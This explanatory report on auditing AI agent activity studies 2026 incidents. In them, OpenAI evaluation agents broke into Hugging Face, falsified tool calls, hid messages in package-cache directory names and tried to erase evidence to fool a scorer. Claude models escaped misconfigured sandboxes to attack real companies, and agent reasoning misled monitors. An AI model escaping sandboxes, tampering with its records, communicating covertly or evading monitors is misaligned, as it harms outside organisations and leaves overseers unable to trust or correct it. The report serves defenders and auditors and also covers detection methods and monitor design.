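Paging someone for every weak signal would be impractical. The Hacker News' *One Missed Threat Per Week* (2026) describes an analysis of more than 25 million alerts from company networks. Nearly 1% of confirmed incidents began with an alert graded low or informational. For an average organisation, that came to about 54 real threats a year among some 450,000 alerts of all kinds, or one in 8,300. A model can read all the alerts and pass on to a person the few that make sense together.

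A prompt response can also end in the wrong decision. On 27 June, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to a port sweep (a search for open services) inside its research environment. Responders correctly traced the activity to an ExploitGym evaluation, and the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. They apparently thought the activity was harmless because people expect odd network activity from a hacking test. Two weeks afterwards, agents in later runs of the same evaluation broke into Hugging Face.

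### Reconstructing 17,600 actions

Hugging Face's staff retrieved some of the agents' logs from the launchpad while stopping the intrusion, according to the company's summary, quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026). The reconstruction relied mainly on these logs, which came from the code-testing application and recorded what the agents had submitted to it, including shell commands. Because the logs were separate from the transcripts kept by OpenAI's harness, they contained the agents' actions but not the prompts behind them.

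The investigators matched the actions with the platform's own records, especially those from the nodes that process datasets, the public interface and the affected containers. For example, if the launchpad's log contained a command to upload a dataset, they could look for a matching upload in the platform's records and then for what the worker did when it opened the file. The ROME team did the same kind of matching in reverse, because it had to start from an effect rather than a list of commands.

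Much of the material was unreadable at first because the agents had split their messages into pieces, compressed them and scrambled them with a key. A plain search of the logs recovered only a quarter of the exposed secrets that investigators found after working out the key. Changing only the secrets found by the plain search would have left the other three quarters in use.

The investigators used language models for most of this work. The models decoded messages, put events in order, listed the credentials the agents had touched and separated real damage from decoy activity. Hugging Face estimates that this took hours instead of days. Investigators can trust the decoding most, because a wrongly decoded message is usually gibberish. The agents' messages also contained checksums, which are numbers calculated from the text that reveal errors. Identifying decoy activity takes judgement, and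 the disclosure doesn't report how often the models got it wrong.

Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a frontier-lab agent intrusion*, an animated replay of the incident, gives the exact total as 17,613 actions. The investigators sorted these into about 6,280 clusters of related actions. The clusters averaged fewer than three actions each, so there was still far too much for a person to read quickly.

*Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) reports that most of the actions failed, so the total is a better measure of the agents' effort than of the harm they did. Adrien Carreira, who helped write the timeline, told Forlini that whenever the agents sent the cloud provider a destructive request, they set an option called `DryRun`, which makes the provider simulate the request without carrying it out. A log search for deletion commands would therefore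 find entries for things that were never deleted, so the investigator has to read the options as well as the command.

### Refusals by hosted models

Hugging Face first tried to analyse the logs with hosted models, which run on their provider's servers. The investigators had to submit many real attack commands, but the providers' safeguards blocked these requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Forlini identifies the models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable, which refused "a large part of that work". The agents were less restricted because OpenAI had deliberately reduced their refusals for the evaluation.

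The investigators switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own machines. Hugging Face ran a compressed version, which needs less memory. Running the model on its own machines also meant that Hugging Face did not have to send an outside provider the logs, which were full of working credentials, including passwords the agents had stolen.

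Hugging Face advises other companies to choose and test a model that they can run themselves before they need it. It adds that its experience is not an argument against safeguards on hosted models. The advice seems sound, since an investigator who discovers the refusals during an attack has to set up a new model while responding to it. Testing the model on real attack data from an old incident would be sensible, because a model that summarises ordinary logs may still refuse a log that contains an exploit.

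Providers can also make exceptions. OpenAI (2026) has since admitted Hugging Face to a programme that gives trusted defenders access to its models for security work. This should help with the next incident, but a company that applies during an attack may not get approval in time.

### What the recovered logs can't prove

A matching pair of records, one from the launchpad and one from Hugging Face's platform, is strong evidence that an action took place, because the agents would have had to forge both records to fake it. But the investigators recovered only some of the launchpad's logs, and the agents also used other routes, so the 17,613 actions listed are a minimum. Other actions may have left no record, or one that nobody has found.

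Hugging Face could not tell from its logs whose agents these were, or how many there were. Its first disclosure described an autonomous framework running an unknown language model, and its later summary still refers to "the agent". OpenAI's records show many agents, working in separate evaluation runs and using two different models. The two companies connected the intrusion to OpenAI's agents on 20 July. OpenAI had found Hugging Face credentials in files from an outside account that its agents had used for storage, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials during its own response. Hugging Face's investigators also found the same account and the host name of OpenAI's package proxy. OpenAI disclosed its role on 21 July, and the incident prompted Anthropic to review its own transcripts.

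Statements about what the agents did not do need more careful reading. Hugging Face found no bulk extraction from its internal database, and according to noze it relied on network flow logs, which record how much data passes between machines. Such logs are good evidence against a large transfer but much weaker evidence against a small one, such as a password of a few bytes. Dubach similarly points out that finding no bulk extraction in the logs reviewed doesn't mean that no data left.

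According to noze, a review of the source code found no unauthorised changes or branches (separate lines of work on the code). Dubach says more narrowly that it found no unauthorised change that shipped. But OpenAI reports that an agent modified a private repository, opened a draft code change and triggered the automatic checks that run on new code, and that the branch was later deleted. Inspecting only the repository's current state would reveal none of this, and `docker diff` has the same limitation, so an investigator also needs the repository's record of events.

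Further evidence appeared after Hugging Face published its timeline. Swarm traces' *Revealing the details of how OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face*, published on 25 September, describes how outside researchers collected links that the agents had made with a public link-shortening service. Each link held a fragment of code and the address of the next link. The researchers followed these chains, reassembled more than 80,000 pieces of code and data, and found that the agents had also tried to delete evidence.

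Hugging Face had not known about this list of links, but told the researchers that the contents duplicated material it already had. If so, the reconstruction was more complete than missing the list would suggest, because a separate search found little new. The two totals are not directly comparable, since one piece of code can appear in many links and one action may need several pieces. The overlap also gives no information about actions that left traces in neither place.

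Even a complete record of the agents' actions might not show why they took them. Hugging Face inferred that the agents were trying to cheat on the evaluation. The five customer datasets the agents opened support this, because the datasets' names and files suggested a link to the benchmark or a related one. SC Media's *Dead drops in public* describes 510 files that a security team recovered from two public repositories used by the agents. The files included tools that searched Hugging Face's systems for the benchmark's name, but also tools for copying disk backups and listing everything in a cloud account. The team could not work out why the agents had changed one container image.

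The wider set of tools doesn't necessarily mean the agents had a wider goal. An agent that doesn't know where the solutions are has reason to look everywhere, and would leave much the same files as an intruder who wanted everything. An investigator would have to read the agents' reasoning in OpenAI's transcripts to tell the two apart, and the agents had altered some of those transcripts.

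## OpenAI, July 2026: when agents altered the records of their own runs

In July and August 2026, two researchers from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, examined those transcripts at OpenAI. They found at least 96 in which an agent had falsified tool calls. They also found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from each other, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through a package service they had permission to use. Anyone auditing these runs would therefore have faced network traffic that looked ordinary and transcripts that were partly untrue.

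### What METR examined

The researchers spent six days on site over three visits. OpenAI limited the investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July and could remove non-public information from the report. METR took no payment, but accepted about $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models for the analysis. It worked mainly from a copy of the agents' message board, with about 1.2 million entries, and about 1,300 transcripts that included the models' reasoning.

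Nobody could read that much in six days, so the researchers gave most of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack on Hugging Face. One agent overlooked a large amount of data when preparing a figure, and another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. The researchers checked samples by hand and noticed no lies, but could not rule out that the agents had misled them.

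METR discovered the falsified tool calls only after OpenAI supplied a second set of transcripts. The first set contained about 285, which OpenAI had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. To test whether these were enough, METR randomly sampled messages from the board and looked for the agents that had written them. It could trace only three of 15 messages about Hugging Face, and OpenAI traced six in a later search. OpenAI then supplied about 1,200 transcripts, some of them duplicates, which it had found by searching for the board's name. With both sets, METR identified a likely author for 99 of 100 sampled messages.

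### Messages that looked like package traffic

The package service was Artifactory, which fetches software from the internet and keeps copies in a cache. The minimal permissions needed to install packages also let agents create directories in this cache, and other agents could read the directory names. On the evening of 8 July, an agent stuck on an impossible task created a directory called `zzHELP_PHASEONE_ARV010841_NO_CONSUMER_SEEK_IDEA`. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages as directory names. They also shared files by splitting them across hundreds or thousands of directory names, which accounts for most of the 1.2 million entries.

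METR examined the contents of the cache rather than a log of network requests, so we have to infer how this traffic would have looked to an auditor. An egress log would probably have contained permitted connections to the package service, much like those from the `pip install` in the worked run. Artifactory's own log might have contained the directory names, but not necessarily who wrote them. Drawing on a talk by OpenAI, Willison (2026) reports in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that the agents used a part of the service that required no login. A log entry for such a request might identify only a network address.

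The agents created about 1.1 million entries between the evening of 8 July and the end of 13 July, or roughly 9,000 an hour. That volume might have stood out, but it is hard to judge because OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents and METR gives no normal figure for comparison. The ratio of writes to downloads might have been a better sign, because an agent that installs packages has little reason to create thousands of directories.

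The names were also unusual. Nearly all the messages began with `zz` so that they would appear at the top of the agents' usual tool's listing, which was in reverse alphabetical order. An auditor could not have known that prefix in advance, but could have looked for names that matched no known package or contained words such as `HELP` and `ANSWER`. Long random-looking strings would have been weaker evidence, since package caches often use them to identify files.

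Timing might also have helped, because agents usually install packages when they need them for a task, whereas an agent following a conversation has to keep checking for replies. By the evening of 9 July, the list of top-level names was 14 MB, so repeated downloads of it might have stood out. Some agents also set up scripts that posted automatically, and regular posts are easier to detect than conversation.

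Training a detector on the service's activity that week would have been risky, because it would have learned to treat misuse as normal. Apart from the messages, the same part of the cache contained about 18.8 million entries. METR estimates from samples that over 90% of these came from agents cheating on security tasks and fewer than 5% from ordinary use. The cache probably understates ordinary use, because many downloads of one package can share a single entry, but there was still a great deal of misuse.

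### The falsified tool calls

The 96 transcripts with falsified tool calls make up about 7% of the set. In one, the recorded command should have printed "REAL" and then paused, but the recorded output is "SPOOFTEST" and the command returned immediately. The agent's reasoning shows that it was checking whether the falsification worked.

All the cases METR found were small tests like this one. It found no transcript in which an agent had falsified many calls to conceal a larger piece of work. METR argues that if such cases existed, it would expect to have found some of intermediate size. This is reasonable, but it depends on the classifiers, GPT-5.6 Sol models that searched the transcripts for particular behaviour. They missed several known cases, including one by the agent that had started the message board, so the true number is probably higher than 96. METR says it can't rule out more sophisticated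 falsification.

The agents left evidence elsewhere in the transcripts. They had to prepare the falsification first, and those steps were visible. They also discussed it openly in their reasoning, which they showed no interest in altering. An auditor who finds such preparation should not rely on the later tool results in that transcript, even if they look normal.

OpenAI reports that none of the attempts it observed to manipulate tool records affected the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately receive. This is hard to reconcile with METR's report of altered outputs in the transcripts that OpenAI gave it, which OpenAI attested were unredacted. Perhaps the graders and monitors use a different record, or OpenAI was describing a different set of attempts. Publishing one affected tool call as it appears in both the transcripts and the logs would help settle the question.

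### An attempt to deceive a scorer

The agents wanted to deceive an automated scorer. In each ExploitGym task, an agent must obtain a secret string, called a flag, by exploiting a particular software weakness. Many agents had tasks that were impossible to solve this way. They worked out how to calculate the flags instead, but based on the paper that describes ExploitGym, they expected a scorer to read their transcripts and reject any flag obtained by the wrong method. According to METR, OpenAI hadn't set up such a check, so the agents could have passed by submitting the calculated flags.

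At least 20% of the agents in the transcripts expressed a clear interest in tampering with their records. Earlier estimates with looser criteria were around 50%. By contrast, METR found only rare and weak reasoning about hiding from people, and OpenAI found little evidence of attempts to thwart human reviewers.

This makes the tampering less sinister than trying to hide the attack from investigators, but the records are still just as unreliable. It also suggests a risk in using the same transcripts to grade and monitor agents. An agent that expects a cleaner transcript to score better has a reason to alter it, and the changes will also mislead anyone who later reads it.

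### Logs within and beyond the agent's reach

An agent can usually edit a log inside its container, as with OpenClaw's files. It can't directly edit a log that the harness keeps on another machine unless it breaks into that machine or obtains a password for it. Some of the agents at OpenAI edited or deleted logs inside their containers, while recognising that a scorer would probably use another copy. These edits didn't affect METR's transcripts, because a separate mechanism recorded them.

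However, keeping the transcripts elsewhere did not prevent the agents from falsifying tool calls. They interfered with the calls on the sandbox's side, so the harness received and saved false results. To trust a tool result, an operator therefore has to protect the programs that run the command and return its output, as well as the file that stores the result.

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, restricts access to some of these components. *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes the company's sandbox platform, which uses AppArmor, a Linux facility that limits which files and sockets a program can use. The AppArmor rules restrict access to the logs and sockets of the component that runs commands in the sandbox, even for agent processes running as root.

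Huang and colleagues say the restrictions are meant to stop agents from finding leftover answers in the logs or forging requests that appear to come from a user. They do not present the restrictions as a way to keep an audit trail accurate, although rules that prevent writing could presumably help with that. Their evaluation measures the platform's performance, not how well these controls work. They report that one agent tried to get around the controls and damaged the file system so badly that it shut down. Like a kernel recorder, AppArmor fails if the agent takes control of the kernel.

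### Outside collection and append-only storage

Copying each log entry to another machine, as already suggested for kernel recorders, works only if the agent can't alter the copies. The collector should therefore use separate passwords and let the sandbox add new entries but not read or change old ones. Otherwise, an agent that finds the collector's password can edit both copies.

Append-only storage goes further by refusing changes to existing entries, whoever requests them. It might have helped with a gap in METR's transcripts, which lost recent activity when OpenAI's containers reset to an earlier state. METR estimates that these resets removed 3% to 4% of what the agents did after finding the board. Some agents tried to trigger a reset to remove evidence of how they had obtained a flag, though METR saw no sign that they succeeded. If the harness had also sent each entry to append-only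 storage as it was recorded, the entries from before a reset would have survived.

An administrator may still be able to delete the whole store or stop new entries from reaching it. According to OpenAI, by 19 July agents had gained administrator rights over a cluster in its research environment and obtained access tokens for its secrets management service. The log store therefore needs administrators and passwords that have no connection with the systems it records.

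Storage limits create another weakness. On DeepSeek's platform, an agent ran `yes`, a command that prints the same line endlessly, and the platform saved tens of gigabytes of output. If a collector discards its oldest entries when full, as Docker's `local` driver does, an agent could deliberately flood the log to erase earlier entries. It is safer to limit each run's output and pause the run when it reaches the limit.

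### Comparing independent records

Outside collection and append-only storage can't correct an entry that was false from the start, so the auditor needs a second record of the same action. Suppose an agent in the worked run made the transcript show `pytest` when it had run `curl`. The proxy's log could show an attempt to reach `example.com` that the tests don't explain. Linux audit records could show the launch of `curl`, provided the agent had no control over the machine that kept them. At OpenAI, agents broke out of their containers into the surrounding virtual machines, so a recorder inside one of those machines would not have been independent enough.

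METR's tracing of 100 messages was a comparison of this kind, because it matched entries in Artifactory with tool calls in transcripts:

| Result of the search | Messages |
|---|---|
| Found the tool call that wrote the message | 93 |
| Found a likely author, but the message came after the transcript ended | 3 |
| Found the author, but a reset had removed the relevant activity | 2 |
| Found a likely author, with no explanation for the missing call | 1 |
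| Found no author | 1 |

At least five of the seven mismatches therefore have a plausible explanation other than deliberate deletion. Like calls missing from OpenClaw's transcripts, a mismatch is worth investigating but doesn't prove tampering.

Accurate times make such comparisons much easier, but METR's transcripts had no times for individual actions. The researchers estimated them from places where an agent had seen the current time, for example by running `date`. When they tested the method on about 139,000 known times, the median error was 12 seconds, 99.8% of the estimates were within five minutes, and the worst was about nine hours off. This estimation is unnecessary if the harness timestamps every tool call using a clock outside the sandbox.

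Agreement between two records is weaker evidence if the same break-in could have affected both. OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July, after agents had gained administrator access to Artifactory, so the agents could have edited messages before OpenAI made the copy. METR found attempts to edit or delete messages but none that succeeded, and considers it unlikely that the agents materially altered the copy.

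The table summarises how each protection deals with the problems in this case.

| Problem | Collection on another machine | Append-only storage | Comparison with an independent record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent edits a local log | Preserves the original | Prevents later edits to the saved copy | Can reveal the edit |
| Agent falsifies a result before the harness receives it | Saves the false result | Preserves the false result | Can reveal it if the other record covers the action |
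| Reset removes recent activity | Preserves it if the collector doesn't also reset | Preserves entries already sent | Can reveal the gap |
| Agent gains control of the log store | Fails | May fail, depending on the administrator's powers | Helps only if the other record is out of reach |

### What OpenAI noticed, and when

Well before the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI's staff saw signs that the agents were communicating. Agents had begun leaving notes for each other in Artifactory in May, during training. The table is based on OpenAI's technical report.

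| Date | What OpenAI noticed | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | A team observed message-board activity and forbidden internet access | Agents continued to use Artifactory |
| 27 June | A port-sweep alert led responders to an evaluation that was using Artifactory as a message board | On-call staff let the run continue |
| 5 July | An alert after an Artifactory outage led responders to unauthorised administrator-level access | OpenAI took the service offline and replaced it |
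| 19 July | An alert flagged unusual identity-related requests linked to Artifactory | OpenAI stopped the evaluations and began a wider investigation |

The volume of agent activity attracted attention only after it made Artifactory unavailable late on 4 July. The evaluations resumed on 7 July, and agents were using a new message board the next day. The next alert in OpenAI's account came about 11 days later, on 19 July, six days after Hugging Face had cut the agents off.

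Responders to the June alert had identified the message board, but OpenAI reports that in early July the leaders responsible for incident response did not know that it existed or why it mattered. This delay also affected later models. According to Willison, OpenAI began training a new, highly persistent model on 11 June with access to Artifactory, where it could benefit from messages left by earlier agents. An alert that describes only a port sweep can't convey this risk, because the responder also needs to know that agents are sharing what they learn and that a model in training may be rewarded for using it.

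OpenAI announced with its report that staff now receive an alert within 30 minutes of a detected problem, and that unresolved problems automatically pause the work. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* describes a newer system with several layers. Probes look for patterns in the model's internal activity, reviewer models examine its reasoning and tool use, and investigative agents can read the full transcript. The probes may be especially useful when an agent falsifies tool results, because they don't depend on the sandbox's record of what happened.

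When OpenAI replayed the July activity through this system, the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents left their sandbox and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. This is encouraging, but a case from September is better evidence, because OpenAI already knew what the July incident looked like when it built the system. In the September case, a model in training reached the internet through a configuration error, and Business Today reports that the system flagged it within 15 minutes. A person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, while the run was still under way.

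Such a system only helps with the runs it covers, and only while it is switched on. In October 2026, METR reported that OpenAI's monitoring had not covered its reinforcement learning runs when external testing of the system began. The same month, OpenAI disclosed that agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring. An operator should therefore keep an independent list of active runs and check that each one is still sending records, so that a missing log triggers an alert.

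## Anthropic's search of 481 million transcripts

OpenAI's disclosure of the attack on Hugging Face led Anthropic to check its own records for cases where a Claude model had reached the internet from a test environment that should have been offline. Anthropic regularly tests how well its models can hack, mostly in environments without internet access. The ROME team had started from a firewall alert and Hugging Face from a known intrusion, but Anthropic had no such lead and searched its transcripts without knowing whether there was anything to find.

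### Four incidents in supposedly closed tests

Anthropic eventually found four incidents. All occurred in capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a machine and retrieve a piece of secret text. The same outside company, Irregular, had built the exercises. According to their prompts, the models had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected. None of the prompts specified which systems were off limits.

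| Model | Runs | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 4 | Attacked a real company with nearly the same name as the fictional target and copied data from its systems |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 1 | Published a malicious package on PyPI, the public index that pip uses, and entered a security company's database with credentials leaked by one of the 15 systems that installed it |
| An internal research model | 1 | Lost its target when the machine shut down, scanned about 9,000 others and broke into one company's system |
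| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | 1 | Made its own target unreachable by mistake, then gained administrator access to an outsider's machine |

Each run involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work, long enough for someone to notice the misconfiguration. Neither company knew about it, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, published on 30 July 2026. Anthropic acknowledges that checking every route to the internet beforehand and monitoring the logs in real time would have revealed the problem sooner, and that both companies could have reviewed the transcripts or network logs more thoroughly.

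Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says the company monitored some high-risk tests in real time, but generally ran automated reviews on only a sample of transcripts afterwards. The sample may have been very small. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security writer's reading of Anthropic's risk report, says the cyber incidents that led to the company's higher risk rating were in a category of traffic sampled at 0.2%. If that rate applied to individual actions in the Mythos 5 run, a monitor would have checked about four of the 1,881 actions.

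The incidents were harder to recognise because the tests were hacking exercises, in which a model is supposed to scan networks and try stolen passwords. The entries for those actions would look the same whether the target was fictional or real. OpenAI's on-call staff had dismissed the June port sweep for much the same reason. The two affected organisations that Anthropic had managed to reach by 30 July had not detected the activity either.

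### The first search and the incident it missed

Anthropic began its review on 23 July and stopped all its cybersecurity tests the same day, after finding transcripts in which Claude might have reached the internet. By the next day it had identified three incidents. They involved six of the 141,006 runs searched, or about one in 23,500.

Anthropic used an AI agent to search the transcripts quickly, a method it calls agentic search. The search missed a set of transcripts from runs that also had internet access. Anthropic found the set in August, while gathering transcripts for an outside investigation by METR, and scanning it revealed the fourth incident. This incident was from January, whereas the July report had dated the earliest incidents to April.

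The failure was therefore in choosing which transcripts to examine, so a better judge of individual transcripts would not have fixed it. METR had a similar problem at OpenAI, where the first set of transcripts omitted most of the agents METR was looking for. An independent list of runs, which billing or job-scheduling records could supply, would reveal any run the search had left out, as it does in live monitoring.

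In the January transcript, the model also repeatedly failed to end its task, an unusual sign unrelated to internet addresses. After making its target unreachable, it tried to end the task with a command, but another misconfiguration prevented this. It tried seven more times. A search for repeated failed attempts to stop would probably have found this run. Such a search would be worth adding to routine monitoring, because Anthropic has found that agents with impossible tasks often look for other ways to complete them.

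### The second search: an address filter and a model review

After finding the fourth incident, Anthropic widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. These included all the transcripts from its Frontier Red Team, which studies dangerous capabilities, as well as many tests unrelated to hacking, reinforcement learning runs and sub-agent logs. The search had two stages:

1. A filter looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses and public IP addresses (the numeric addresses that machines use on the internet).
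2. Claude reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts that the filter had flagged.

IP addresses are a convenient sign of internet access because some ranges are reserved for private networks. An address such as `10.0.4.12` can only belong to a private network, so a filter can discard it without interpreting the transcript. But an address outside those ranges doesn't prove that the agent reached the internet. It may come from a documentation page stored in the sandbox, a failed request or the model's memory. The worked run's `curl https://example.com` would pass the filter even though the proxy refused the connection. Claude therefore had to separate such cases from real access and harm.

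The search found the same four incidents, involving seven runs, and no others of similar or worse severity. This does not rule out milder cases. In a separate review of its recent internal tests, Anthropic found several misconfigurations that models had used, but none had led to a break-in outside the sandbox.

Anthropic already knew about all four incidents when it began scanning 481 million transcripts, although The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that the scan was needed to find them. The larger search is mainly evidence about how many comparable incidents remained to be found.

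### How many alerts would be true

The address filter passed 9.2 million of 481 million transcripts, or 1.9%, to Claude for review. Anthropic doesn't report Claude's false-positive rate or how many transcripts it flagged, but suppose Claude caught all seven affected runs and wrongly flagged 0.1% of the other transcripts that passed the filter. It would then raise about 9,200 false alerts, and only about one alert in 1,300 would be true.

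The share of alerts that are true depends on three numbers: the share of transcripts that contain an incident (*p*), the share of those incidents that the detector catches (*d*), and the share of harmless transcripts that it wrongly flags (*f*):

share of true alerts = (p × d) / (p × d + (1 − p) × f)

Here *p* is 7 divided by 9.2 million, *d* is 1 and *f* is 0.001, which gives 0.076%. The next table keeps *p* and *d* the same and varies the assumed false-positive rate.

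| False-positive rate | False alerts | True alerts | Share of alerts that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 92,000 | 7 | About 1 in 13,000 |
| 0.1% | 9,200 | 7 | About 1 in 1,300 |
| 0.01% | 920 | 7 | About 1 in 130 |
| 0.0001% | 9 | 7 | Nearly half |

For about half the alerts to be true, the review could wrongly flag at most one harmless transcript in 1.3 million. Catching more incidents would barely help, because there are only seven. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) describes this problem in security monitoring generally, where the false alarm rate limits how effective a detector can be when intrusions are rare. The fallacy is to conclude from a detector's low error rate that its alerts are probably right, without considering how rare the events are.

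The filter reduces the number of false alerts but doesn't eliminate them. If Claude had reviewed all 481 million transcripts with the same assumed error rate, it would have raised about 481,000 false alerts. Removing 98% of the transcripts first removes a similar share of those alerts and most of the cost of running the model. However, the search finds an incident only if both stages catch it. If the filter caught 90% of incidents and the review caught 90% of those, the search would catch 81% overall. The two-stage check in Claude Code involves the same tradeoff.

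Even 9,200 alerts are too many for most teams to read. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic's regular monitoring of internal traffic sends researchers about 50 agent runs a week for manual review. At that pace, reviewing 9,200 alerts would take about three and a half years. An operator doing a similar search would therefore need another step, such as sorting alerts by severity or grouping runs that contacted the same outside address. Grouping would have combined the four Opus 4.7 runs, which all attacked the same company. Asking the same model to review its alerts again might help less than expected, because it could repeat its mistakes.

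### Which monitors would have caught the incidents

Anthropic also tested whether its existing monitors would have caught the incidents, by running three kinds of monitor on the transcripts of the first three incidents. The cyber classifiers are small detectors that stop customers from using Claude for hacking. Auto mode checks each action in Claude Code before it runs. The offline monitor is a model that reads transcripts afterwards, including the agent's reasoning, followed by a filter to remove false positives.

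| Monitor | Mythos 5 | Opus 4.7 | Internal research model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber classifiers, scoring actions only | Over 40% of turns flagged | Over 40% of turns flagged | Over 40% of turns flagged |
| Auto mode | 66% of actions blocked | 55% of actions blocked | 7% of actions blocked |
| Offline monitor | About 1% of actions flagged | About 50% of actions during the attack flagged | Caught, because the model described the harm |

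The cyber classifiers would have been of little use in the tests themselves, although they have the best results in the table. When Anthropic included the instructions, the classifiers triggered within the first 7,000 tokens (words or parts of words), before the model had done anything, because the instructions described an attack. They would presumably also trigger on a properly closed exercise. Anthropic uses neither these classifiers nor auto mode in its hacking tests because they flag so much.

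Anthropic reports that a newer monitor reliably catches these incidents. It looks specifically for sandbox escape attempts and unexpected internet access, then blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. This suits the problem better because the monitor doesn't have to flag hacking in general. But Anthropic built it after the July discoveries and gives no figures for its detection rate or false positives. Like OpenAI's replay of its July activity, the test shows that the monitor can detect incidents its designers already knew about.

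Anthropic suggests that auto mode's figure for the internal research model may be low because the run looked unusually like a normal exercise, and the monitor had instructions not to block intended exercise activity. The percentages for the other two incidents might overstate how well auto mode would have done, because an agent can try again after a block. In a few experiments that continued the run from a blocked action, Mythos 5 often tried to get round the block, but only with simple changes that the monitor usually blocked again.

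### How the agent's reasoning misled a monitor

The offline monitor would probably have missed the Mythos 5 incident, which concerned Anthropic most. The model repeatedly wrote in its reasoning that its surroundings were simulated, which led the monitor to treat the activity as permitted. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and gave the monitor only user messages, tool calls and results, the share of actions it flagged rose from about 1% to about 50%.

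The original flags covered one per cent of the 1,881 actions, or about 19. A reviewer who read any of them might have found the incident. But ordinary hacking tests probably produce a few flags too, so 19 in a run this long might not have stood out.

Anthropic's own investigators made a similar mistake. In July they reported that Claude had believed the real systems were part of the exercise. In September they wrote that they should not have made such strong claims based only on what Claude said it believed. Three later experiments had given them reasons for doubt:

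- They showed each tool result to a separate copy of Mythos 5, without the rest of the run. These copies judged that 79% of the results probably came from real systems. During the run, the model had clearly recognised the evidence as real for only 1% of its actions.
- They restarted the run from the point where the model was about to commit to the PyPI plan, after editing a tool result to look more real. The model now acknowledged that the target might be real 88% of the time, up from about 11%, but it acted outside the sandbox about as often as before.
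- They interrupted the run to ask about real-world harm. Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm 13% of the time, but 27% when told that its answer was private.

Anthropic found no evidence that Mythos 5 knew its reasoning was misleading, and suspects that having already started on a plan influenced how the model interpreted new evidence. However, a sincere but biased explanation can mislead a monitor as easily as a lie.

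Auditors can adapt the experiment with separate copies into a practical check by giving individual tool results to a fresh model, asking what they indicate, and comparing the answers with the agent's own interpretation. A large difference is a reason to read that part of the run closely. The check requires many extra model calls and will miss evidence that makes sense only when several results are combined, so it is better suited to runs that have already raised some suspicion.

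Asking the agent directly is less reliable. Opus 4.7 at first said in 75% of its answers that it had permission to access the real company's system. When Anthropic asked who had granted permission and whether it covered a real company, the model always admitted that it had no permission. A monitor that asked only one question could have recorded either answer.

### Judging actions without the explanation

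If an agent's reasoning can mislead a monitor, one remedy is to withhold it. In Claude Code's auto mode, the classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic withholds the agent's explanations so that the agent could not persuade the classifier to make a bad decision, and withholds tool results to defend against prompt injection.

As a result, if an agent cancels "job abc123" and the user never named that job, the classifier can't determine whether the agent found the identifier in a search or invented it. Anthropic also tried giving the classifier only the tool calls, without the user's messages. That version missed the fewest dangerous actions, but it blocked actions that users had clearly asked for.

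Although reading the reasoning hurt with one incident, the offline monitor would have missed another without it. It caught the internal research model only because the model's reasoning identified the harm. The monitor did not flag the user messages, tool calls or results in that run, perhaps because they did not clearly show that the attacked system belonged to an outsider. Auto mode, which ignores reasoning, blocked few actions in the same run.

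Research on simpler tasks has found both effects. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined reasoning models given misleading hints. A monitor that read only the final answers would have missed 55.4% of the cases in which the reasoning acknowledged a hint's influence. In 11.8% of the cases where a hint influenced the model, neither the reasoning nor the answer mentioned it. *The Ends Justify the Thoughts* (2025), by contrast, found that a monitor that had correctly flagged a broken rule from the answer alone sometimes changed its verdict after also reading the model's reasoning, and that this became more common as training continued.

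An operator can run two monitors, only one of which sees the agent's reasoning, and investigate when either raises an alert. The verdicts need to stay separate because the reasoning can still lead a single monitor that reads everything to ignore an action it would otherwise have flagged. Running two monitors also produces more false alerts. If each wrongly flagged 0.1% of 9.2 million transcripts, together they could raise up to 18,400 false alerts.

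### Unrecorded runs and signs outside the filter

A transcript search misses any run that wasn't logged. ai.rud.is describes one such case from Anthropic's risk report. An employee whose AI use was not logged gave an agent an open-ended task on a sensitive computing cluster. Old instructions led the agent to start sub-agents with permission checks turned off, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. People found out because the jobs were gone. Anthropic believes the sub-agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but has no monitoring record to confirm this.

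Other runs may have transcripts that contain none of the signs the filter looked for. A script can contact an outside server without printing anything, and the address then appears in the transcript only if the agent wrote it there. An agent can also reach the internet through an internal service with a private address, as OpenAI's agents did through their package proxy. Anthropic gives public IP addresses and web addresses only as examples of the signs it used, so the filter may have covered some of these cases.

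The search found all four known incidents again, but this is only modest evidence that it was sensitive. A search with an independent 50% chance of catching each such incident would still find all four about 6% of the time. The four also came from exercises by one company, and Anthropic knew about them before it ran the search. An incident in a different environment might look quite different.

A random sample of the rejected transcripts would reliably reveal only common problems. Suppose reviewers read 3,000 of the 472 million rejected transcripts and found nothing. At 95% confidence, they could rule out a rate above about one in 1,000, but that would still allow some 472,000 incidents. To show that fewer than ten remained, they would have to read about 140 million transcripts. An easier test would be to plant copies of known incidents, with the addresses and wording changed, and count how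 many the search finds.

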